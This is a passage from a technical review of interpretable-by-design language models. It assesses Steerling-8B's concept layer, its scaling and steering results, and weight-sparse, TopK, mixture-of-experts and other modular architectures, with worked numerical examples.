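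A list also leaves things out. The coded loan model would do well on Laub and colleagues' requirements, which cover curves and interactions but not whether people understand the names. This omission hardly matters to insurers, who already know what their rating factors mean, but it would matter to a hospital that borrowed the list. Whoever writes the list may also choose requirements their own product already meets. A regulator could write it instead, but would still need studies with actuaries or customers to find out whether models that meet the requirements are easier to understand.

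The two approaches can be combined, because a shared definition can leave blanks to fill in for each task. Guide Labs' definition comes closest, with blanks for the question, the interventions, the tolerance and the coverage. It lacks one for the person using the explanation, which Marconato and colleagues and the symmetry accounts include. With that added, the makers of the pneumonia model could claim that, for nurses on a particular ward, the model's explanations use only factors the nurses interpret correctly, predict the effect of changing any one factor to within two percentage points of risk, and account for 90% of each score. Others could test that claim and find it false, and another hospital could check whether its own nurses and patients are similar enough for the claim to apply.

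## Whether a layer of named concepts scales to large language models

The concept bottleneck model for birds relied on photographs that people had already labelled. A large language model trains on too much text, about too many subjects, for people to label by hand. Even complete labels would leave out some of what the model needs, such as spelling, grammar and many small habits of language that nobody would list as concepts. Building named concepts into a language model therefore requires automating the labelling and giving the model somewhere to represent what the labels don't cover.

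### Before Steerling-8B

In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Das and colleagues automated the labelling of images with concepts. They asked a language model which visual features distinguish each class, then scored every image on those features with a network trained to match images to captions. This let them build a concept bottleneck for ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, without any hand-labelled concepts.

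Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues did something similar for text with CB-LLM, in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2025). ChatGPT supplied the concepts for tasks such as sorting news articles and judging reviews. To generate text, CB-LLM also needs an unlabelled path alongside the concepts. Gao and colleagues describe how adversarial training can keep concept information out of such a path. A second network is trained to detect the concepts there, while the model is trained to make that detection fail. Madsen and colleagues consider CB-LLM's concept lists high in quality but far too narrow for a model that also handles code, mathematics and scientific writing.

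In *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (2025), Tack, Lanchantin and colleagues introduced CoCoMix, which takes its concepts from the features of a sparse autoencoder on an existing language model rather than from a predefined list. They trained a new model to predict these features and mixed the predictions back into the new model's activations. The new model learned from less text, but somebody still has to interpret its concepts, because they are whatever features the autoencoder found.

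According to *From Found to Designed* (2026), language-model researchers have only recently begun to treat concepts as part of a model's core structure. The largest public attempt is Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs.

### Labelling a trillion words automatically

Guide Labs built its concept list with a pipeline called Atlas. Madsen and colleagues cut 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of about 150 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model then gave each chunk ten to fifteen free-form tags. The tags for a passage on catching rare Pokémon included "gaming", "random-generation" and "neutral".

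This produced 14 million different tags, many of them near-synonyms such as "missing pet" and "missing dog". The researchers grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters, dropped about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the language model name the rest, and merged those that overlapped. They ended up with 33,732 labels. About 33,600 describe subject matter, and the others cover tone, references to demographic groups and topics related to AI alignment. A smaller network was then trained to assign the labels, and it annotated about 11 billion chunks.

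The labels are noisy. A language model rated their relevance from 1 to 5, where 2 meant weakly present and 3 moderately present. The original tags averaged 3.62, but the smaller network's labels for new text averaged 2.94. Madsen and colleagues count any rating of 2 or more as a success, which is a generous threshold. The names seem better, since people in a small study rated them at least as highly as human-written names.

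### Splitting the hidden state

Steerling-8B generates text by masked diffusion. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens, fills them in over several steps, though not strictly from left to right, and then moves on to the next block.

At each position, the main body of the network, or backbone, produces a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state, h. An ordinary language model combines h with a list of weights W_y for each possible token y. The result is the token's logit, the score that determines its probability. Steerling-8B first splits the hidden state into three parts:

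h = k̂ + û + ε

The known concepts, which have Atlas labels, make up k̂. Each has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction Kᵢ, and k̂ is the sum of all the kᵢKᵢ. The unknown concepts in û work the same way, with activations uⱼ and directions Uⱼ, but the model learns about 101,000 of them without labels. The residual ε is whatever is left. Because the last step is linear, the logit splits up too:

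ℓ_y = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Suppose the model is completing "If he keeps your deposit, you can take him to…" and we want to explain the logit for "court". The numbers in this example are invented. The real model can use up to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts for each token.

| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: tenancy law | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
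| Known: civil litigation | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Known: casual tone | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Unknown concept 481 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Unknown concept 7,205 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Residual | | | 0.9 |
| **Logit for "court"** | | | **7.0** |

If someone switches off "tenancy law" and leaves the other parts alone, the logit falls by exactly 1.8, to 5.2.

### Why the exact sum isn't enough

This sum is exact, as Guide Labs emphasises, but it would be exact for any concepts, because the residual is h minus the two concept parts. *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) writes out the model's main operations in 33 lines of code, where one line subtracts the concept parts from the hidden state and the next adds them back. If we replaced all the concept directions with random ones, the residual would absorb the difference and the model would make the same predictions.

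The concepts therefore get their meaning from training, which minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

- The language-modelling loss rewards the model for predicting the masked tokens.
- The concept loss penalises activations that disagree with the Atlas labels. Because a label covers a whole chunk, the model first estimates the chance that the concept appears anywhere among the chunk's masked tokens. Activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, for example, give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.78.
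- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the correct known concepts.
- The independence loss penalises linear correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't carry the same information.

Training also drops the residual at random, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later. Without the residual, the parts no longer add up to h, and the model has to rely more on its concepts.

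Early in training, the model's concept activations are mostly wrong, so the researchers replace them with the correct labels, a technique called teacher forcing. They do this every time at first and half the time by the end of pretraining, the main training run. They then reduce it to zero during mid-training, a shorter second run. Teacher forcing also limits concept leakage, because the language-modelling loss can't add extra information to activations that the labels have replaced.

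A forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, warns that training on concept labels could make a model appear interpretable even if the labelled concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. Dropping the residual partly addresses this concern. But when the finished model runs normally, with its residual in place, removing the concept layer would leave every prediction unchanged. The model is a borderline case under Gao and colleagues' causal test, because changing one activation while holding the residual fixed does change the output.

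The evidence on how much the model needs its residual is mixed. Guide Labs reports in *Steerling-8B* (2026), its announcement of the model, that removing the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But in trials with a 1-billion-parameter model, Madsen and colleagues found that leaving it out hurt capability enough that they kept it. Both results could be right, since a model might need the residual to learn well but depend on it less afterward.

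### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive models, which write from left to right, and diffusion models, each with and without concepts. For each of these four families, they trained four to six sizes of model at each of four compute budgets and found the lowest loss for each budget. They fitted a scaling law, L = aC^α, where L is the loss, C is compute and α determines how fast the loss falls. They also fitted a second formula that includes an irreducible loss, which no amount of compute or data could remove. The ranges are 90% intervals.

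| Family | Exponent α | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The Guide Labs team write in their summary that the concept models follow the same slope as the ordinary ones, with a small constant gap. The table doesn't support this, because the exponents, which are the slopes, differ in both pairs by more than their intervals allow. Taken literally, the exponents mean that a thousandfold increase in compute would reduce the loss of the concept models by 7% (autoregressive) or 12% (diffusion) relative to the ordinary ones, and that with enough compute the concept models would overtake them.

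Madsen and colleagues think the steeper slopes come from using the same 33,732 labels at every size. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the smallest model's parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B's, so it handicaps small models more than large ones. This explanation is plausible, but it undermines the test. If routing predictions through concepts harmed performance slightly more as models grew, the shrinking handicap could hide the increase. The study is some evidence against a steep increase in this harm, but it doesn't show that the harm stays constant.

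The 4% figure also holds only if the list of concepts stays the same size, but Guide Labs hopes to expand it to millions. Each known concept takes up 4,096 numbers in each of two tables. With a million known concepts, the tables would hold about 8 billion numbers, as many as all of Steerling-8B, unless the designers compressed them as they already do for the unknown concepts.

The compute budgets that Madsen and colleagues list run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs (arithmetic operations), a factor of about 50, although they describe the range as three orders of magnitude. For the families with concepts, the factor is 31. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, about 250 times the largest budget in the study.

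Extrapolated to Steerling-8B, the formula with an irreducible loss predicted a loss of 2.61, and the simple power law predicted 2.25. The actual loss was 2.72. The first formula's error of 0.11 means the model gave the correct tokens about 10% less probability, on average, than predicted. That is a good forecast, and it suggests that developers can use small concept models to plan large ones. But these results only compare concept models with each other, so they don't show how much the concepts worsen performance. Measuring that would require training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on the same text.

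### Do the concepts improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues tracked four measures of interpretability, all of which improved with compute on both kinds of backbone. They then used the small diffusion models to forecast Steerling-8B's values, once from compute alone and once from the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
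|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (0 to 1) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Label alignment (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Compute alone fits the small models loosely, explaining between 49% and 75% of the variation among them. Madsen and colleagues highlight that Steerling-8B's independence loss was better than the forecast from compute. But it was far worse than the other forecast, which fits the small diffusion models much better, explaining 94% of the variation in this measure compared with 75% for compute.

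A concept loss of 0.002 could be close to useless as evidence, because a model that ignored the text and gave every label the same small probability would score about 0.0023. That baseline is so low because the annotating network assigned only about eight of the 33,732 labels to each chunk of held-out text. Guide Labs reports a more reassuring figure of 96.2% AUC for Steerling-8B's concept detection on held-out text. AUC is roughly the chance that text containing a concept scores higher for it than text without it.

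Concept contribution is the measure most likely to mislead. It adds up the sizes of the known and unknown parts of a logit and divides by the total including the residual. The invented example scores (2.4 + 3.7) / 7.0, or 87%, almost the same as Steerling-8B's 0.876. But the named concepts supply only 34% of the example's logit, and a reader can't do much with "unknown concept 481". The unknown concepts learn to reproduce whatever the known ones miss, so we should expect a high score even if the names explain little. The share due to named concepts alone would be much more informative.

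Label alignment tests the concept names. A language model rates how well the label of each known concept matches the tokens that the concept's direction promotes most. On the rating scale, 3 means that the tokens partly represent the concept and 4 means that they mostly do, so the score of 3.77 is decent. The rating doesn't measure whether the concept becomes active at the right time.

### Benchmarks

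Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size, which other groups had trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% lower in relative terms than the other six models' average of 57.8%. It beat Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), each trained with about twice as much compute as Steerling-8B.

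Steerling-8B compares less favourably with LLaDA 8B, the closest comparison, which is also a masked diffusion model but used about twice the compute. LLaDA 8B averaged 61.8%, and on school maths problems it scored 70.3% against Steerling-8B's 44.4%. The concepts may not explain the maths gap, since Steerling-8B's pretraining text contained little mathematics. But because the models' training data differed, it is equally hard to conclude from these results that the concepts don't reduce performance.

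The gap widened after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. On a partly different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6%, compared with 54.7% for LLaDA and 55.4% for Llama 3 8B.

### What went wrong in training

Madsen and colleagues openly report that their model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, began to fall midway through pretraining and eventually dropped about a quarter below its peak. They traced the decline to a schedule that hid more and more of the text, up to about 80%, which left the model too little context to learn from.

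In the final third of the run, the independence loss rose sharply because the known and unknown concepts had begun to carry overlapping information. By then the model was training on heavily masked text and using its own concept activations more than the correct labels. Mid-training on another 150 billion tokens, with a balanced masking schedule and an extra independence penalty, lowered the loss from 1.91 to 1.55. Instruction tuning then raised it to 2.86.

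Neither problem was visible in the earlier trials with 1-billion-parameter models. The forecasts behind the scaling claim also come from small models, so they may not account for problems like these.

### Steering compared with prompting

If the model uses its concepts, strengthening one should change what it writes. The researchers steer Steerling-8B by adding a concept's direction to the hidden state at every masked position, from a chosen layer of the backbone onwards. They tested this on 72 random concepts late in pretraining. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for how strongly it expressed the concept and one for quality. The researchers combined the two averages with a harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

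Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than naming and describing them in the prompt (1.07 against 0.91). But it made the writing worse, with a quality score of 0.97 against 1.59 for prompting, so prompting scored higher overall (1.16 against 1.02). Steering also failed on many of the less common concepts, about a third of which never became active at any strength the researchers tried. Pretraining had not included injected directions, so the model had not learned to respond to them.

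Mid-training therefore included four short phases in which the researchers injected a concept where the text expressed it and trained the model to activate that concept and favour words typical of it. The combined score rose to 1.15, about the same as prompting scored before mid-training. The researchers left prompting out of the second comparison, but its score may also have risen, because mid-training improved the model in other ways too.

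An earlier test in *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) covered 100 concepts and 2,000 texts. Steering raised the concept score from 0.02 to 0.78 and kept 84% of the original quality, but this test didn't compare steering with prompting either. Nguyen argues that prompts are unreliable because users can override them, and that they don't show which internal mechanism produced the result. Those are good reasons to want steering even if it only matches prompting, but neither experiment tested whether steering is harder to override.

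### An independent test

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing Steerling-8B's concepts could correct cases where it missed a medical hazard. They used 400 short medical cases, 144 of which described a hazard that needed action. They set the activations of 20 relevant concepts directly rather than adding a direction in the backbone.

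The test focused on 132 hazards in cases written by a physician. Steerling-8B caught 47 of them and missed 85. Surprisingly, the best setting was switching the relevant concepts off, which corrected 17 of the misses but made the model miss 25 hazards it had caught. Switching off random concepts corrected 26 misses and introduced 29 new ones. The difference between relevant and random concepts was not statistically significant.

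This is the only evaluation of Steerling-8B from outside Guide Labs discussed here, and it is a poor test of the concept layer. The model could hardly do the task even before steering, since over all 400 cases it flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. Basu and colleagues also generated the original answers with random sampling, and they mention switching to deterministic output only for some methods they tried on another model. If steering did nothing and each new answer were a fresh draw with a 36% chance of flagging a hazard, about 36% of the misses would be corrected and 64% of the correct answers would become misses. Switching off random concepts gave similar rates of 31% and 62%.

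They suggest that the concepts have little influence because 99.92% of the activations were below 0.01, but that leaves about 27 active concepts out of 33,732, roughly what a model that uses 32 at a time should have. They also describe the labels as medical, although only about 8% of them are. Still, the result does not support the claim that editing concepts corrects mistakes. In Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary model, adding a direction computed after training corrected 19 of 79 misses and made only 4 of 65 correct answers wrong. A fair repeat of the experiment would use a task that Steerling-8B can do, deterministic output and the version trained to respond to steering.

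### How the model does on its authors' own conditions

Madsen and colleagues require five things of an inherently interpretable model: nativeness, agreement, validity, interpretation and coverage. Steerling-8B's concepts do best on agreement. If someone edits one activation and holds the other parts fixed, the table of contributions predicts the change in the logit exactly. But this holds only for the final step, not for the steering method, which acts inside the backbone, or for the text that follows a changed token.

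Nativeness holds in the same limited sense, since the concepts affect the output when someone edits them but cancel out otherwise. Validity is reasonable after mid-training, because the model was trained on both corrected activations and injected directions. Interpretation is partial, since the known concepts get decent scores but three quarters of the concept list has no labels fixed in advance. The model meets an 80% coverage threshold only if unnamed concepts count.

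The model also has to identify which input words mattered. The team defines a word's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces it. They estimate this with integrated gradients, a post-hoc method that averages gradients at points between the mask and the real word. Steerling-8B has a real advantage over ordinary models here because it learned to handle masks by training on masked text. But the points in between are blends of a mask and a word, which the model was never trained on. The usual form of the method also changes all the words together, so one word's score may not equal the effect of masking that word alone. Masking each word in turn would measure this effect directly but would require one run per word.

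To trace an output to its training data, the system searches the 11 billion stored chunks for the ones most similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues state that this measures similarity, not influence. If the model gives bad legal advice, the search will find texts about the same area of law, whether or not they caused the mistake.

Everything below the concept layer is as opaque as in any other language model. The layer might show that "state capitals" helped to produce "Austin", but not whether the model first inferred that Dallas is in Texas. Madsen and colleagues accept this. They limit their guarantee to particular questions about an output, describe their design choices as first attempts, and call Steerling-8B "not a fully transparent model". The opacity also limits what the scaling result shows, because any penalty they measured comes from labelling only the model's last step. Making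 the backbone understandable as well could bring a much larger penalty.

Steerling-8B was also trained with far less compute than frontier models. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 500 times as much as Steerling-8B used, and the leading models of 2026 are well beyond that model. Extrapolating from Steerling-8B even to Meta's 2024 level of compute would be a bigger jump than the one from the largest models in the scaling study to Steerling-8B.

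## Whether sparse and modular designs scale to large models

Steerling-8B's concept layer leaves the rest of the model opaque. Other designs try to simplify the computation itself by restricting how many connections a network has, how many of its parts are active at once, or what each part can compute. Designers don't name the parts in advance, but these restrictions may make it easier for people to work out what each part does.

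### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, each neuron can read from and write to every channel of the running total that the layers pass along. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained transformers in which each neuron has only a few connections (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025).

The method changes one step of ordinary training. After each update, it keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to exactly zero. If a matrix contained only the weights 0.8, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.6 and could keep two, it would become 0.8, 0, 0 and −0.6. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough.

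The network starts with all its connections. Over the first half of training, the researchers gradually remove connections until, in the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero. Most of the models have eight layers and 2,048 channels, and all were trained on Python code.

### Finding a circuit and testing it

A circuit is a small part of a network that can carry out a given behaviour on its own. The OpenAI team wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each task.

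They gave every node an on/off switch, where a node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one channel. A node that is off stays frozen at its average activation over the training data, so it can't respond to the input. The researchers then left the weights alone and trained the switches to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes left on)

where λ sets how much a smaller circuit is worth. A switch jumps between off and on, which gives training no slope to follow, so they used the slope of a smooth curve instead. They kept the smallest circuit that reached a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

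This procedure, called pruning, optimises the circuit to do the task with everything else frozen, so its success on that test is guaranteed. In the more informative reverse test, the researchers froze only the circuit's nodes, and performance on the task collapsed. The model therefore needs those nodes, but it may not use them in the way the pruned circuit does. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) reports pruned circuits in which some nodes had a different function than in the full model.

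### How one circuit closes a string

Suppose the model has read `print("hello` and must close the string. The OpenAI team traced the computation:

1. In the first layer of neurons, one neuron activates on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head looks back for the position where the first neuron was active.
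3. The head copies the second neuron's value from that position. A positive value makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single one more likely.

An attention head gives each earlier position a weight proportional to exp(query × key). Here the query is a constant and the key comes from the first neuron. With an invented query of 5, and keys of 0 for `print`, 1 for `("` and 0 for `hello`, the weights are in the ratio 1:148:1, so the opening quotation mark receives almost 99% of the attention. If the second neuron's value there is +1, the head passes on about +0.99, and the model closes the string with a double quotation mark.

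The complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so someone could plausibly examine all of them, including the 32 that this task doesn't use. Some of the circuit's nodes also respond to other things elsewhere in the training data.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and another checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. But the average falls as the text gets longer. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but if the text reaches 20 tokens with no more brackets, the average drops to 0.1, the same as for one bracket in 10 tokens. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues predicted that long lists would therefore cause the model to miss the nesting.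 The full, unpruned model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability.

This is better evidence than circuit size because the explanation predicted errors on inputs the researchers hadn't used to find it. But they fully traced only three circuits, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. The bracket circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace it without knowing the task in advance.

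### What happens to circuits as models grow

Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models (ordinary models, with nearly all their weights nonzero) with about the same training loss. Drori mostly reproduced this result with models trained on English stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two pronoun tasks, but on a question-mark task only some did, and the difference was smaller.

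In a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same gives both better predictions and smaller circuits. The same number of connections can then be arranged in more ways, and each neuron has fewer of them.

This is encouraging for larger models, but there are two problems. First, the researchers found that training on more text improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Developers of large language models train on enormous amounts of text, so this could cancel some of the benefit of width. Second, the team had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which Barez and colleagues still described as a challenge in November 2026. Steerling-8B has at least 80 times that many parameters.

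### Explaining one weight at a time

Circuits explain behaviours that a researcher has already chosen. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) instead examines whether a short rule can describe when a single weight matters, across all the text a model might see.

They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then looked at those places and proposed up to 100 rules in the form of short Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". Two checks determine whether a rule is good:

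recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

inverse = 1 − (L_elsewhere − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

L₀ is the intact model's loss, and L_removed is the loss without the weight. L_rule is the loss when the weight is kept only where the rule holds, and L_elsewhere is the loss when it is kept only where the rule doesn't hold. A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring the weight only on `import` and `from` lowers the loss to 2.001, while restoring it everywhere else lowers it only to 2.009. Recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.1. The rule passes, because the researchers require a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25. They also reject rules that hold at more than half of all positions, because a rule that is always true would otherwise get a perfect score.

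A rule could pass by luck, so they retested each one on ten new samples of text. They called a weight robustly interpretable only if its average score was high enough and reliably above chance.

| Model | Pass on one new sample | Robustly interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model (Python code) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model (stories) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model (same architecture) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
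| Pythia-70m (dense, general text) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The dense models are essential for comparison because they show that a language model can find a rule that seems to work for many weights in any network, and that most of these rules fail on further samples. Drori's two models are the fairest pair to compare because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times as many robustly interpretable weights as the dense one.

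The percentages cover a sample of nonzero weights in the layers of neurons. The abstract gives a higher range, 12 to 31%, which doesn't match the robust rates in the results. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that zero weights are trivially interpretable, so most parameters in these sparse models have an explanation. This is true but not very reassuring, because only the nonzero weights affect the model's output, and at least 85% of those sampled have no robust explanation yet.

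Some of those weights may still have simple functions that the rules can't express, because the rules can refer only to nearby tokens and not to an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". Among the weights with the largest effect on the loss, about a quarter passed. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the four models always ranked in the same order. Even a perfect rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

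A dense network can fail this test and still have readable parts, because a neuron combines many weights. Arora and colleagues, for example, found that they could describe a computation in an ordinary language model about as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

### Keeping only a few neurons active

A network can also keep all its weights but use only a few neurons at a time. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did this in October 2026 with small models trained on children's stories. Each layer of neurons computes

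output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

V_in and V_out are ordinary weight matrices, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the K largest activations and sets the others to zero. Each layer of the main model has 8,192 neurons, and only 8 can be active for each token.

A language model tested how readable the neurons were by describing each one and then using the description to pick out texts that activate it. Guessing would score 0.5. The descriptions scored 0.866 for the sparse model and 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss. A dense model with as many neurons as the sparse one scored 0.667, so most of the improvement comes from sparsity rather than the extra neurons. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons nearly reproduced the model's prediction, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

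### Splitting the network into experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large layer of neurons with many smaller networks, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and the layer computes

y = g₁(x)E₁(x) + g₂(x)E₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)Eₙ(x)

where Eᵢ is an expert and gᵢ is the weight the router gives it, which is zero for most experts. Developers already use this design in many of the largest language models because it saves computation. If it also made models more readable, interpretability would benefit from an architecture that companies want anyway.

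There is some evidence that sparse and modular designs scale to large models. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) found that experts in language models mix unrelated concepts less than ordinary layers do and often specialise in narrow linguistic tasks. The researchers labelled hundreds of experts automatically, without training a sparse autoencoder. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), toy mixture-of-experts models kept concepts more separate than dense networks with a similar loss. But these models were trained on artificial data, and the paper leaves open whether the result holds for large transformers. Knowing which expert was active also reveals little about what happened inside it, since an expert can itself be a large network.

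Some designers therefore change the experts. Gao, Meng and colleagues, in their survey of interpretable language models, describe three such designs:

- **MoE-X** uses ReLU inside each expert, so many of an expert's activations are exactly zero.
- **MONET** aims for so many experts that each can represent a single feature. It builds them by combining shared pieces. With 500 first halves and 500 second halves, for example, a model could form 250,000 experts while storing only 1,000 pieces.
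- **Mixture of decoders** has the same aim but builds its many small layers by factorising one large block of weights.

### Changing what each step computes

Four other designs replace some of the network's usual operations with more readable ones.

A Backpack model gives every word in its vocabulary several fixed vectors, one for each sense. To predict the next word, it adds up the sense vectors of the words so far:

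y = Unembed(α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₙvₙ)

Each v is a sense vector, each α is a non-negative weight that depends on the context, and Unembed turns the sum into scores for the possible next words. For example, "bank" might have one vector that favours words about money and another that favours words about rivers. An editor who changes the river vector knows that the change affects the output only through this sum. But the sum doesn't explain how the model computed the weights α.

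Codebook features make a network choose from a fixed list of internal states. At chosen points, the network replaces its activations h with the sum of a few vectors from a learned list, the codebook:

h ≈ c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ

The codebook design resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the codebook is part of the model during training and later layers receive only the codebook vectors. People still have to work out what each vector means.

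B-cos networks change how a neuron responds to its input. An ordinary neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds the results, so a large input can produce a large output even if it hardly resembles the weights. A B-cos neuron computes

‖x‖ · |c|ᴮ · sign(c)

where ‖x‖ is the size of the input and c is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Take an input of size 10. With B = 1, the output is 9 for a close match (c = 0.9) and 3 for a poor one (c = 0.3). With B = 2, the outputs are 8.1 and 0.9, so the close match counts nine times as much instead of three. Training therefore pushes the weights to line up with the evidence for the task. For any given input, the whole network also reduces to a weighted sum, whose terms show what each part of the input contributed.

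Designers of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks usually build the curve on each connection by adding up fixed bumps B₁, B₂ and so on:

ψ(v) = c₁B₁(v) + c₂B₂(v) + … + cₘBₘ(v)

Training adjusts the coefficients c. A curve with ten bumps has ten coefficients where a standard network has one weight, but researchers can sometimes replace the curve with a formula.

Gao, Meng and colleagues don't give comparable model sizes or accuracy losses for the mixtures and these four designs, so the table describes the evidence for them in words.

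| Design | Formula or rule | Largest or typical test | Known or expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Keep only the largest weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Sparse Transformer | V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x)) | Five layers, children's stories | Eight times as many neurons at equal loss |
| MoE-X, MONET, mixture of decoders | Σ gᵢ(x)Eᵢ(x) | MONET only in small or moderate models | Uneven routing, neglected experts |
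| Backpack | Unembed(Σ αᵢvᵢ) | Language models, including one for Chinese characters | Meanings may not simply add up |
| Codebook features | h ≈ Σ cⱼ | Fairly small language models, few tasks | Unknown for larger models |
| B-cos | ‖x‖ · abs(c)ᴮ · sign(c) | Pretrained language models after fine-tuning | Possible loss of flexibility |
| Kolmogorov–Arnold | Σ ψᵢ(vᵢ) | Unproven for large language models | Slower, less stable and often less accurate as size grows |

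### Slow computation on current hardware

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If that ratio held for larger models, training a weight-sparse model to match Llama 3.1 405B would take roughly 4 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations.

A network in which only 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero should need far less arithmetic than a dense one of the same width, but current chips can't take much advantage of this. An Nvidia H100 does about 989 trillion operations per second in the units that multiply dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in its other units, which have to handle scattered weights. The researchers found that using the slower units saves time only when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. The chip can also speed up matrices in which at least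 two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but by a factor of two at most.

New chips would help, but weight-sparse models would probably still be less efficient than dense ones. A chip for scattered weights needs wiring to send each weight to the right place, which takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Training is even harder to make efficient, because the program must also compute updates for the zeroed weights to determine which should become nonzero again. The team therefore expects weight-sparse models never to match the efficiency of dense ones, and doesn't propose them as replacements for leading models.

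This objection applies to some sparse designs more than others. A mixture-of-experts model skips whole experts and runs the rest as dense blocks, which suit the hardware. TopK falls in between. The network has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the 8 largest, so it can save work only in the second matrix.

### Unstable training and routing

Sparse models are also hard to train, even with enough computing power. The OpenAI team needed to limit the size of each update and raise the learning rate slowly at the start. Removing connections gradually helped substantially, but it makes the early part of training dense, which would take a great deal of computing power for a large model. Many neurons also stopped activating, which wasted part of the network.

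Dead neurons also limited the Sparse Transformer. With 16,384 neurons per layer and 8 active, almost 23% were dead, even though the program restarted inactive neurons every 1,000 steps. Korznikov's team chose the version with half as many neurons, of which only 3.5% were dead.

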